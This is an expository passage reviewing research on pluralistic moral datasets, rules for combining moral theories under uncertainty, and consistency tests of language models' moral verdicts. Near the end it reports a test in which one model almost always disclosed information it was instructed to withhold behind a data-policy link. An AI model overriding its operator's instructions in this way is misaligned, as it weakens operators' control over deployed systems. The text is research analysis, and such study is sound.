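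Their simpler version learns one number for each annotator and answer and adds it to the network's score. Suppose the network's score for the lie corresponds to a 60% probability of "wrong". Adding 1 for a strict annotator raises this to about 80%, and subtracting 1 for a lenient annotator lowers it to about 36%. This version can represent people who are strict or lenient in general, but not someone who is strict about lies and lenient about broken promises when both fall under the same theme. The fuller version can, because it learns a separate weight for each annotator on each of 256 features of the text.

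Ren and colleagues scored the models on how well they predicted individual annotators' labels. The average F1 score was 62.6 for a standard model that did not distinguish between annotators, 66.8 with the simple adjustment and 72.8 with the fuller one. The gain was largest for purity (from 56.3 to 72.9) and smallest for fairness (from 69.7 to 74.9). Since random errors would not be predictable, much of the disagreement must come from stable differences between annotators.

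Those differences may not be moral, because the annotators were identifying themes in tweets rather than judging acts. One person might apply the label "purity" more readily than another without caring more about purity. Some groups of annotators also labelled few or none of the same tweets, so a difference between two people in separate groups could partly reflect the tweets they saw.

Predicting each person's judgements well enough to know when people will disagree is harder still. In their study of values behind political arguments, Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's labels, then looked for cases where the predictions differed. This method detected disagreement with an F1 score of at most 0.36, worse than random guessing. Models trained directly to predict whether people would disagree did much better than guessing. A builder who mainly wants a model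 to recognise contested cases should therefore train it to predict disagreement.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses information about individual annotators to predict how each would vote. The user chooses the make-up of the jury whose predicted votes are combined. A hospital that wanted advice about comforting lies might choose a jury with as many patients as doctors. The choice of jurors affects the verdict as much as a voting rule does, but at least the user can see it. The jurors never consider the case, however, so they cannot ask for more information or change one another's minds.

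Choosing jurors by demographic group also gives limited information about how they will judge. Xu and Jurgens report that age, gender and race often influence judgements of offensive language but explain little in some other tasks, and that group membership doesn't reliably predict an individual's answers. They also cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model that imitates someone's past answers will learn some of that inconsistency.

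### Three kinds of pluralistic model

The same choices arise for chatbots that give moral advice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and each needs different information from the dataset.

| Kind | What the model does | Its response to the question about the lie | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains both the case for honesty and the case for kindness | Which views are reasonable, and why people hold them |
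| Steerable | Answers from a perspective it is given | "Wrong", if the user asks for the view of someone who puts honesty first | Answers linked to people or perspectives |
| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as a population | "Wrong" about 60% of the time | The number of people who gave each answer |

(The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people in a society regard as acceptable to express.)

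A consensus dataset leaves out contested cases, so it can't supply the information in the last column for them. Scruples provides counts, and ValuePrism provides considerations on each side. A dataset with individual answers comes closest to supporting a steerable model, if it has enough answers from each person.

The three kinds of model also differ in consistency. A distributional model fails same-case consistency by design, which is fine for simulating an opinion poll but would be odd for advising husbands. A steerable model can be consistent within each perspective if that perspective is coherent. An Overton model avoids contradiction but leaves the husband to decide.

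Somebody also has to decide which answers are "reasonable", and this can't be decided by counting how many people gave each answer. A view with 40% support may be a prejudice, while the first people to oppose slavery in some societies were a tiny minority. An Overton model that treated every recorded view as reasonable would present the prejudice as reasonable too, and requiring a minimum level of support would exclude the early abolitionists.

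Researchers have continued to work on all three. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalised models, which adapt to one user's values, as a form of steerable pluralism, and notes that long chatbot answers already tend to include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to present several views. An earlier system combined a general model with separate models for different communities, and needed another model to merge their answers.

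### Agreement for different reasons

A consensus dataset can conceal disagreement even in the cases it keeps, because people may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* with 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. They selected cases that seemed to call for moral thought rather than common knowledge. Three annotators from a pool of five gave a verdict on each case. In three of the parts, they also chose their reasons from a list that included harm, honesty and promise-keeping. Seven language models did the same.

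Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the cases. The annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate, 88.1%, so even after the original filter, two people judging a case disagreed about one time in eight.

The judges agreed much less about reasons. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of reasons that two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge cites harm and honesty and another cites only honesty, the result is 1/2.

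| | Between annotators | Between commercial models | Between annotators and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Most of the variation in reasons already exists among the people, although Machidon and colleagues emphasise the difference between people and models. Annotators' reasons overlap with the models' only slightly less than with each other's. The classification of excuses is better evidence of a difference. In one case, someone is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong, apparently judging the theft rather than the excuse. Across all the excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common classification (37.9%),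 while the commercial models classified 57% as "morally wrong".

The reasons that people and models gave may differ from what produced their verdicts. The five annotators also came from similar Central European backgrounds, and some of the disagreement may be about how to use the list. But the results support a serious objection to storing verdicts alone. Suppose two people condemn a doctor's comforting lie to a dying patient, one because the patient needs the truth to make decisions and the other because doctors have promised to be honest. They may disagree about the same lie from a friend, who has made no such promise. A dataset that contains only their verdicts on the doctor doesn't show how to extend those verdicts to other cases.

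*Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports something similar for models meant to follow the policies of particular organisations. In one area of work, the models' final answers were similarly accurate even though their decision processes differed widely in how well they followed a policy, so testing only the answers would have missed the difference.

### Minorities and moral change

The most common argument for keeping disagreement is that filtering and majority votes erase minority views. If 60 of 100 people call an act wrong and 40 disagree, a majority vote records only "wrong", while a filter removes the case and loses everyone's answer. Neither leaves any sign that the question was contested. This matters to anyone who uses the model, because a program that has the 60–40 split can ask for more details or refer the question to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that systems should detect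 such cases and act differently on them, which is why they collected their contested stories.

Yet a 95 to 5 split can be more dangerous than a 60 to 40 split if it makes a shared mistake look certain. If 97 of 100 people surveyed in a slaveholding society called slavery acceptable, the 95% rule, which excludes the husband's lie as too controversial, would keep slavery as a clear case and label it "not wrong".

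Talat and colleagues point to the end of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people as changes that required dissent. They conclude that people need to be able to challenge norms, which requires seeing what those norms are. In their view, a model that gives moral verdicts lets people neither see the norms nor challenge them.

Keeping the dissenting answers only partly meets this objection. In the survey on slavery, a pluralistic dataset would preserve three people's answers, and a model trained on it might give "wrong" a probability of 0.03. The abolitionists had arguments that other people could hear and answer, which helped them win, but a count records only that someone dissented. Builders who want to preserve dissent should therefore record people's reasons as well as their answers.

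The beliefs Mill described, which everyone in one age shares, are a harder problem. If nobody dissents, a pluralistic dataset contains the same answers as a consensus one, and neither shows that opinion will change. The best a builder can do is date the judgements, collect new ones later, and avoid treating unanimity as proof.

Published guidelines may help debate more than a record of the disagreement does. A person who objects to the rule "a lie is acceptable if it hides nothing important" can say why and propose another. It is harder to argue with a probability of 0.6 inside a trained model. Talat and colleagues would probably not accept either guidelines or recorded disagreement as a substitute for public debate. They want researchers to make current technology safer without having it make moral judgements, much as a seat belt protects people without any understanding of ethics.

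### Prejudice and the limits of diversity

Critics of pluralistic datasets correctly point out that a record of disagreement is not a verdict, but a builder can add a rule for reaching verdicts without destroying the record. A builder who has every answer can later apply the 95% rule, take a majority vote or choose a jury, but none of these is possible for cases that were filtered out. Collecting the extra answers is expensive, since an accurate distribution requires dozens or even hundreds per case, according to Röttger and colleagues. But ETHICS had already collected five answers to many of its examples before reducing them to one label.

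The stronger objection is that such a dataset preserves prejudice along with legitimate dissent. Suppose 70 of 100 people in a town think it acceptable to refuse to hire Roma people. A model that follows the majority will permit this. The 95% rule would drop the case, so the model wouldn't be trained on a discriminatory label, but it might still permit the discrimination when asked. If 97 people shared the prejudice, the filter would keep the case with its discriminatory label. A builder who wants the model to forbid such discrimination has to label it wrong on her own judgement, whichever design she uses for other cases.

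Keeping individual answers can also help researchers find prejudice. Röttger and colleagues cite work showing that annotators who are not Black are more likely to label African American English as toxic. Researchers could discover this only because they knew who gave each label. If the dataset had kept only the majority label, the bias would have looked like a property of the posts.

Recruiting people from different backgrounds doesn't guarantee different moral views. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Ten people from one street might disagree about the husband's lie more than a panel from ten countries would. To find out whether a sample includes people who put kindness before honesty, the builder has to ask them about those values.

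Measured moral agreement depends as much on which cases are included as on who judges them. When Hendrycks and colleagues had annotators in India label the test cases on everyday morality, the majority's answers matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. But the cases had already passed a filter for agreement among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the team took a majority vote among the Indian annotators too, so the high match rate doesn't by itself show that these countries largely share a morality. A comparison of their moral views would have to include the cases that the filter removed.

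## Can a model hold several moral theories and still act consistently?

A pluralistic dataset preserves people's disagreements until someone needs a verdict, and a model can treat moral theories the same way. It holds several conflicting theories, gives each a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1), and combines them only when it has to act. Philosophers developed this approach for moral uncertainty, the state of being unsure which moral theory is correct. The husband may be fairly confident that honesty comes first and still think there is a real chance that it doesn't, but he has to give his wife an answer today.

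In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued for building moral uncertainty into machines. According to the summary in *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021), designers had tried to base moral machines on a single theory, but nobody had resolved the disagreement between theories. He argued that a morally uncertain machine could act before philosophers settle that disagreement, and could draw on the varied values people hold. Bogosian took his method from the philosopher William MacAskill, who treats theories as voters whose weight depends on the credence given to each.

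### Expected choice-worthiness

The most influential rule for combining theories treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each theory *t* gives each act *a* a score, W_t(a), for its choice-worthiness. If C(t) is the credence in the theory, the expected choice-worthiness of the act is

W(a) = Σ C(t) × W_t(a),

and the model chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose the husband considers two theories.

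| | Credence | Lying | Telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A (honesty first) | 0.6 | −10 | 0 |
| Theory B (kindness first) | 0.4 | +5 | −20 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | −4 | −8 |

Lying scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4, and telling the truth scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8, so he should lie, even though lying is wrong on theory A, which he thinks is more likely. Telling the truth scores 10 points more than lying on theory A but 25 points less on theory B, and 0.4 × 25 is more than 0.6 × 10.

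The two theories still contradict each other, but the model does not assume either is true, and it assigns each act a single total. As long as the credences and scores stay fixed, it always gives the same verdict on the same case, and it cannot rank act A above B, B above C and C above A, though the quality of its verdicts depends on the scores.

### Comparing one theory with another

Theory B does not fix the size of its unit. If we divide both its scores by four, they become +1.25 and −5, and theory B still recommends the lie. But the total is now −5.5 for lying and −2 for telling the truth, so the husband should tell the truth. Dividing theory B's scores by any number above 5/3 has the same effect.

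Adding the same constant to both of theory B's scores, by contrast, does not change the choice. If we add 100, both totals rise by 40 and the lie still has the higher total. So the husband needs to know whether the difference between lying and telling the truth matters two and a half times as much on theory B as on theory A, or less than that. He does not need to know how good either act is in absolute terms. It is hard to see how he could find this out. A utilitarian can at least measure differences in well-being, but someone who believes in a duty not to deceive has no quantity to compare with them.

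One response is to rescale every theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same. In a choice between two acts, this always favours the act with more credence behind it, here telling the truth. But if the model rescales each case separately, a theory on which white lies are trivial and torture is monstrous counts equally in both cases. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, similarly reject rescaling because high stakes can be part of what a theory claims. International law prohibits torture whatever the consequences, and a theory with the same prohibition would lose its point if its scores had to resemble those of other theories. Szabo and colleagues instead assume that all the scores are already on one scale, as the rule itself does. This makes the mathematics possible but does not answer the husband's question.

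### When an unlikely theory decides everything

If theories keep their own stakes, one with very high stakes can determine the choice even when the model gives it little credence. Szabo and colleagues imagine a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the right-hand room will die without help. The left-hand room has four residents, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory slightly favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people (−1 for left, −2 for right). A theory of strict duties treats abandoning someone in plain danger as far worse (−10,000 for left, −1,000 for right). The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the theory of duties. Weighted by credence, the left room's total is −100.99 and the right room's is −11.98, so the robot goes right, as it would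 if it followed the theory of duties alone.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues define it as a systematic weakness in a rule, because there is nothing wrong with an unlikely theory breaking a tie. A rule is fanatical at level *k* if, whatever theories and acts we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that then determine the ranking by themselves. They prove that expected choice-worthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. The husband's case shows how the proof works. The model scores lying 4 points above telling the truth. If we add a third theory with a credence of 0.001 and shrink the other credences in proportion, the verdict reverses if the new theory scores telling the truth more than 3,996 points above lying.

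Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores for each act, up to a chosen share *k* of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. With *k* at 0.1, the robot ignores the theory of duties and goes left. The husband's verdict does not change, because each of his theories has more than 0.1 of the credence. This rule is still fanatical at levels above *k*. The highest-median rule gives each act its middle score, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical at any level below one half. However, if one theory has more than half the credence, its score is always the middle one and the other theories have no influence, so the husband would have to tell the truth even if theory B scored doing so at minus a million.

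Szabo and colleagues admit that this may be a serious drawback, and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. People buy smoke alarms because of fires that will probably never happen, and it seems reasonable to take similar care over a small chance of doing something terrible. It is hard to allow for this without letting any theory decide the outcome if its supporters write down a large enough number.

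### Following one theory, voting and parliaments

Other rules don't compare the sizes of scores. The simplest is "my favourite theory", which Gustafsson and Torpman defended in 2014. The husband acts on the theory he thinks most likely, so he tells the truth. His choices are then as consistent as that theory. But the rule's result depends on how we count theories. If theory A turns out to be two theories with credences of 0.3 each, both of which condemn the lie, theory B becomes his favourite and he should lie.

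MacAskill suggested using the Borda count, with theories as voters. Suppose the husband can also change the subject, and considers three theories:

- Credence 0.4: truth, change the subject, lie
- Credence 0.35: lie, change the subject, truth
- Credence 0.25: change the subject, lie, truth

The truth gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, the lie 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95, and changing the subject 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.5 = 1.25. If he followed his favourite theory, he would tell the truth, which theories with a combined credence of 0.6 rank last. The Borda count instead picks changing the subject, which no theory ranks last. It needs only rankings, so Bogosian's supporters say it overcomes the problem of comparing theories. But it does so by ignoring how much is at stake, and adding a clumsier version of an option can change the winner, as it can when people vote.

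Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a moral parliament in 2009. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates debate what to do. With 60 delegates for theory A and 40 for theory B, a simple vote would favour telling the truth. If the delegates may bargain, theory B's delegates could offer their votes on other matters in return for allowing the lie, since they care more about this case. Bargaining would take account of the stakes for each theory without a common scale. It would also make the verdict on the husband's lie depend on what else was on the agenda, so two identical lies could get different verdicts.

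| Rule | Verdict in the two-theory case | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness | Lie | Nothing, but it needs a common scale |
| Trimmed mean (*k* = 0.1) | Lie | Extreme scores with little credence behind them |
| Highest median | Tell the truth | Every theory but the one with most of the credence |
| Favourite theory | Tell the truth | All other theories |
| Borda count | Tell the truth | The size of the scores |
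| Parliament | Depends on how delegates decide | Depends on how delegates decide |

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, built a parliament of 100 delegates from the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine users. They wrote six principles as simple rules, such as saving the most human lives or protecting pedestrians who are crossing legally. They measured a user's credence in each principle as the share of that user's choices that clearly fitted it, averaged the credences across users, and allocated seats in proportion. The delegates voted on each crash without debate, by majority, by Borda count or by deferring to the largest group.

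The Borda count appeared to respect the most principles on average, but Kuilman and colleagues declined to call it significantly better because the result depends heavily on which principles they could formalise. They left out virtue ethics because they found no good way to formalise it. The number of seats each theory gets also depends on how finely one divides the theories. Three of the six principles are versions of utilitarianism, and a choice to save the larger of two groups of adults fits all three, so utilitarians can gain seats merely by having more versions on the list. Because each crash offered only two options, the Borda count differed from a majority vote mainly in letting delegates award no points when their principle did not settle the case.

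### Programs with several theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was among the first papers to apply these ideas to a learning program. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to evaluate acts when it is uncertain which moral theory is correct. Szabo and colleagues cite this work when discussing the requirement that a rule respond to what is at stake, which the Borda count does not meet.

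Martinho and colleagues estimated both theories and credences from people's choices. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to accept or reject 16 transport policies that would raise or lower car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. A statistical model sorted the commuters into three classes, each with its own weights for these consequences. About 14% cared only about tax, 22% cared most about travel time, and 65% wanted improvements on everything, especially injuries. The researchers treated each class's weights as a moral theory and its share of the population as the credence in that theory.

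Martinho and colleagues then compared a "morally uncertain" system that used all three classes with a "morally certain" one that used a single set of weights for everybody. The two systems disagreed on 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies (1.7%), and in those cases the options were nearly tied. They take these disagreements as a sign that moral uncertainty matters. But each class's score is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, plus a constant for or against change, and averaging such sums gives the same ranking as one sum with averaged weights. The uncertain system therefore behaves exactly like a certain system with slightly different weights, and nobody could tell from its choices that it holds three theories.

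A newer program keeps the theories visible in its output. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, trained a model to read a description of a moral case and return a probability for each of 15 "subtheories", such as act utilitarianism, Kantian duty and the ethics of care. They used 450 cases, 30 for each subtheory, mostly from online forums, and a language model wrote more where they could not find enough. The same language model scored how well each case fitted consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, with the scores adding up to 1. The program picked the labelled subtheory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Its accuracy was 85.56% without the theory scores and 77.78% with only the text. These accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of 90 cases, so adding the theory scores probably led to about three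 more correct answers.

These probabilities indicate which theory best fits the reasoning in a description, not which theory is probably correct, so they shouldn't be read as credences. The program might give the husband's lie 0.7 for the ethics of care and a soldier obeying orders 0.7 for Kantian duty, but moving from one story to the other is no reason to change one's mind about which theory is true. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not resolve conflicts between theories. It gave its top choice a probability above 70% in only about 15% of cases, and they suggest sending uncertain cases to a person.

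### Deliberation instead of a formula

Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that Bogosian's approach starts from a mistake, because it treats moral disagreement as uncertainty about which theory is correct. In his view, conflict is part of morality itself, so someone who knew everything about ethics would still face competing reasons. He also objects to systems that contain several theories but apply only one to each decision, since they leave out what the other theories would have contributed.

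Yaacov's proposed system would use language models to reason in words. It would first draw up a "moral map" of the people and interests involved, and exclude arguments that fall below a moral threshold, such as a defence of discrimination against a religious minority. It would then look for a way to satisfy every claim. In one of his examples, a robot nurse puts a quiet fan beside a patient who wants a breeze, rather than opening a window and chilling the patient in the next bed. If the system found no such solution, it would look for a compromise, or for a way to compensate for the claim it sets aside. Only then would it weigh the remaining reasons and choose, and the losing side might still be owed an apology. Yaacov allows the system to express the weights as credences, but they measure how much a reason counts, not how likely it is to be valid, so they resemble the weights of pro tanto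 duties.

A system like this might find the husband something to say that is both true and kind, which no formula for choosing between "lie" and "tell the truth" can do. When there is no such answer, it still needs weights, which it would learn from choices made in the local community. Communities could therefore reach different verdicts on the same lie, which Yaacov accepts as long as both verdicts are above the threshold. He excludes even a well-known theory when it goes too far, for instance when it forbids killing one person to save a million. He leaves open which moral texts the system should learn the threshold from. Yaacov presents the system as a conceptual blueprint, and nobody has built or tested it.

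### Overruling every theory at once

A model that ranks acts by expected choice-worthiness, with fixed credences in the theories, ranks one act above another whenever every theory does. This is the weak Pareto principle, which Arrow also required of voting rules. Szabo and Modgil (2025) show in *Accounting for Context* that the model can violate this principle if its credences depend on the situation.

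There is a practical reason to let a theory's credence vary with the act being judged. A small robot in a fire can reliably follow a simple rule but cannot reliably predict distant consequences, so it should rely less on theories that require such predictions. In the formal model, each theory starts with a credence and gets a number between 0 and 1 for how well suited it is to judging a particular act in the circumstances. The model multiplies the two and rescales the results so that the credences for each act add up to 1. A theory can then have one credence for judging the left room and another for judging the right.

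In their example, the robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. Under one theory, act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of everything. Under another, two-level utilitarianism, it follows rules where it has them and calculates only where it doesn't. It has a rule about saving the patient but none about insulin. The credence in two-level utilitarianism therefore rises from 0.4 to about 0.87 for the right room, where the rule applies, and stays at 0.4 for the left.

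| | Credence (left) | Score (left) | Credence (right) | Score (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories score the left room higher, yet the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with any method that meets two conditions. The first is that circumstances can turn the initial credences into any others. The second is that if one theory scores act A higher than the same or another theory scores act B, some credences make the method choose A over B. Expected choice-worthiness meets the second condition, and both adjustments they consider meet the first.

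Szabo and Modgil do not regard this as a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men overall, although individual departments admitted a larger proportion of women, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. But the comparison seems to count against Szabo and Modgil's view. Berkeley's overall figure was misleading, and the departments' figures showed how they treated women. By the same reasoning, we should trust the two theories, which agree, and distrust the total.

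The result also depends on where each theory's zero point is set. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the left room still scores one point higher on that theory, but the totals become 1 for the left and 0 for the right. With fixed credences, such a change could never affect which room has the higher total.

Another way to represent the robot's doubts about its forecast is to change the scores and leave the credences alone. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the blockade will end soon and the insulin will make no difference. This halves both theories' scores for the left room, to 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, the left room's total is 1.1 and the right room's is 1.2, so the robot still saves the patient. But the right room now scores higher under two-level utilitarianism too, so the robot no longer acts against both theories. Uncertainty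 about insulin supplies is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it has no obvious bearing on whether utilitarianism is true.

### Can popularity serve as a credence?

All these rules need a credence for each theory, and researchers who build such systems often take these credences from surveys. Martinho and colleagues redefine the credence in a theory as the share of the population that holds that theory, and Szabo and Modgil use the same proxy.

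But 60% support for a theory doesn't make it 60% likely to be correct, just as the survey on lying didn't make the lie 60% likely to be wrong. Nor can we get the share of support for each theory from that survey, because it collected only verdicts.

A builder could reply that the share measures how much say each view should have in a system that acts for everyone, and is not meant as evidence. That position is defensible, but it justifies the model by fairness rather than uncertainty. It also affects which rule to choose. Szabo and colleagues object to fanaticism mainly because it lets a view with hardly any support determine what society does. This objection is strong if 0.01 is a share of the population, but weaker if 0.01 is the probability that an act is a terrible wrong, since a careful person might well refuse to take that risk.

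In a society where 97% accept slavery and 3% condemn it, a trimmed mean with *k* at 0.1 would discard the abolitionists' view before averaging. Expected choice-worthiness could still favour abolition. If slavery is 1 point better than abolition on the majority's theory and 100 points worse on the abolitionists', abolition wins, because 0.03 × 100 is more than 0.97 × 1. But the same calculation would let a sect with 3% support outlaw a harmless religion it considered monstrous, since the sect's share and scores could be the same as the abolitionists'.

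## Is consistency a good test of a moral model?

Whichever rule a builder uses to combine theories, she can check whether the model gives the same verdict on the husband's lie when she describes the lie in different words. She can do this even though she has no known right answer to compare the verdict with. Some researchers think consistency tests like this should replace tests of whether a model gets moral questions right, or at least come before them.

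### Testing without an answer key

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 (75%) compared the models' judgements with a reference, such as crowdworkers' labels, and 28 (41%) tested consistency. Only 10 (15%) checked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range.

Snoswell and colleagues want to change these priorities. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so a single reference answer has to come from aggregating their judgements, and different methods of aggregation give different answers. They would instead hold a model to the standards that people in a pluralistic society expect of one another. It should give verdicts within an acceptable range, have adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar situations alike, and make only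 reasonable mistakes. People can predict and cooperate with someone who meets these standards even if they disagree with her.

Inconsistency also reveals mistakes when nobody knows the correct verdicts. If a model forbids a lie in one description of a case and permits it in another description of the same case, at least one verdict is wrong by any standard that gives the case a single verdict. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs is therefore wrong in at least 10% of its answers to those pairs.

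*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 datasets and proposes measuring consistency and certainty. The paper calls a model semantically consistent if it judges a case the same way when the case is paraphrased, and logically consistent if its judgements follow from a guideline the tester supplies, such as a moral theory. Tests of certainty check whether the model is less sure where moral theories disagree, or where people do.

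### How to score consistency

| What the tester does | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the case | "He lied to spare her feelings" becomes "He told her something untrue so that she would not be hurt" | Gives the same verdict |
| Changes an irrelevant detail | He lies on a Tuesday instead of a Sunday | Gives the same verdict |
| Changes a relevant detail by degrees | The lie hides a larger and larger debt | Keeps its verdict, or moves in one direction |
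| States a principle | "Judge as someone who puts honesty first" | Gives the verdict that the principle implies |

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, turn some of these tests into scores. Suppose a tester asks a model about the lie 100 times in each of five wordings, and it answers "forbidden" in 90%, 90%, 90%, 20% and 10% of the runs. The average rate is 0.6, and the variance of the five rates is

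s² = (3 × 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5²) / 4 = 0.17.

Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024, so Libert and colleagues subtract this, which leaves 0.1676. They then divide by 0.3, the largest variance that five rates can have. The stability score is

S = 1 − √(0.1676 / 0.3) ≈ 0.25.

A model that answered "forbidden" 60% of the time in every wording would score 1 for stability. To identify models that answer almost at random, Libert and colleagues add a score for decisiveness, D = 1 − 4p(1 − p), where *p* is the average rate of "forbidden" answers across all wordings. This model scores 0.04. But a model that gives the same answer to any one wording at least 80% of the time can also score 0.04 if its usual answer changes between wordings. A low score can therefore come from the wording as well as from chance.

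The monotonicity score is the net change in the rate of "forbidden" judgements across a series of related cases, divided by the total movement. If the hidden debt grows in five steps and the rate goes 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, the score is 0.8/0.8 = 1. If the rate goes 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, the net change is still 0.8 but the total movement is 1.6, so the score is 0.5.

The last score, "Pareto viability", uses versions of a dilemma in which new information leads everyone affected and every authority to favour the same option. If the model picks that option in a share *c* of these cases, it scores 2c − 1. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

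### Results on language models

Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. One agent detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene before a legal review. Another can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The third is instructed to link to a financial company's data policy, but the user wants a direct answer. Rewording a scenario changed how often a model chose an option by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. The models did better on monotonicity, scoring below 0.9 in only 5 of 27 combinations of model and job. Success in one job did not predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 overall on the leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

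The 99-point shift came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the same model gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs of paraphrases, or nine when it reasoned before answering. Models from four other families, including GPT-5.5, also gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points. The 99-point shift is a worst case, from dilemmas that Libert and colleagues designed to have two defensible answers. Current models may well be consistent on many cases and inconsistent on a few.

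A larger study of older models supports this. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 altered versions of 2,939 recent stories from the Reddit forum that ETHICS and Scruples drew on.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (share of stories on which three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
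| Small edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| Added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, free answer | 55.0% |

The last figure is probably too high, because another program had to infer a verdict from each free answer, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time. When the story changed, verdicts that blamed the other person were fairly stable (8.9% changed), while verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed much more often. Four models that reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the tests of instructions.

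In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues put irrelevant passages, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. In clear cases, unpleasant passages made Llama-3.2-3B over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule. But pleasant and neutral passages also made it less likely to follow the rule, so much of the effect may come from having any extra text. Llama-3.2-3B is also a small model, and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct.

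Models also have trouble keeping to a stated principle. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three models to answer as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. Each model answered three versions of a scenario under one theory. With help from Gemini and human annotators, the researchers translated the answers into logical formulas and found contradictions in up to 78% of pairs, depending on the theory and scenario. The models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the three versions differed slightly in their moral tension, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified. According to Clausen and colleagues, an earlier study by Rao and colleagues found that models applied a stated policy inconsistently when it conflicted with Western values.

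### Consistent and wrong

On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time, and Kimi K2.6 withheld it as instructed 85–90% of the time. Their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended the two policies to score similarly because they consider both defensible, but the scores can't distinguish a defensible policy from an indefensible one. A model that screens job applicants could get full marks while rejecting Roma candidates, provided it did so however the application was worded, became stricter for more senior jobs, and made an exception only when the employer and everyone else concerned asked for one.

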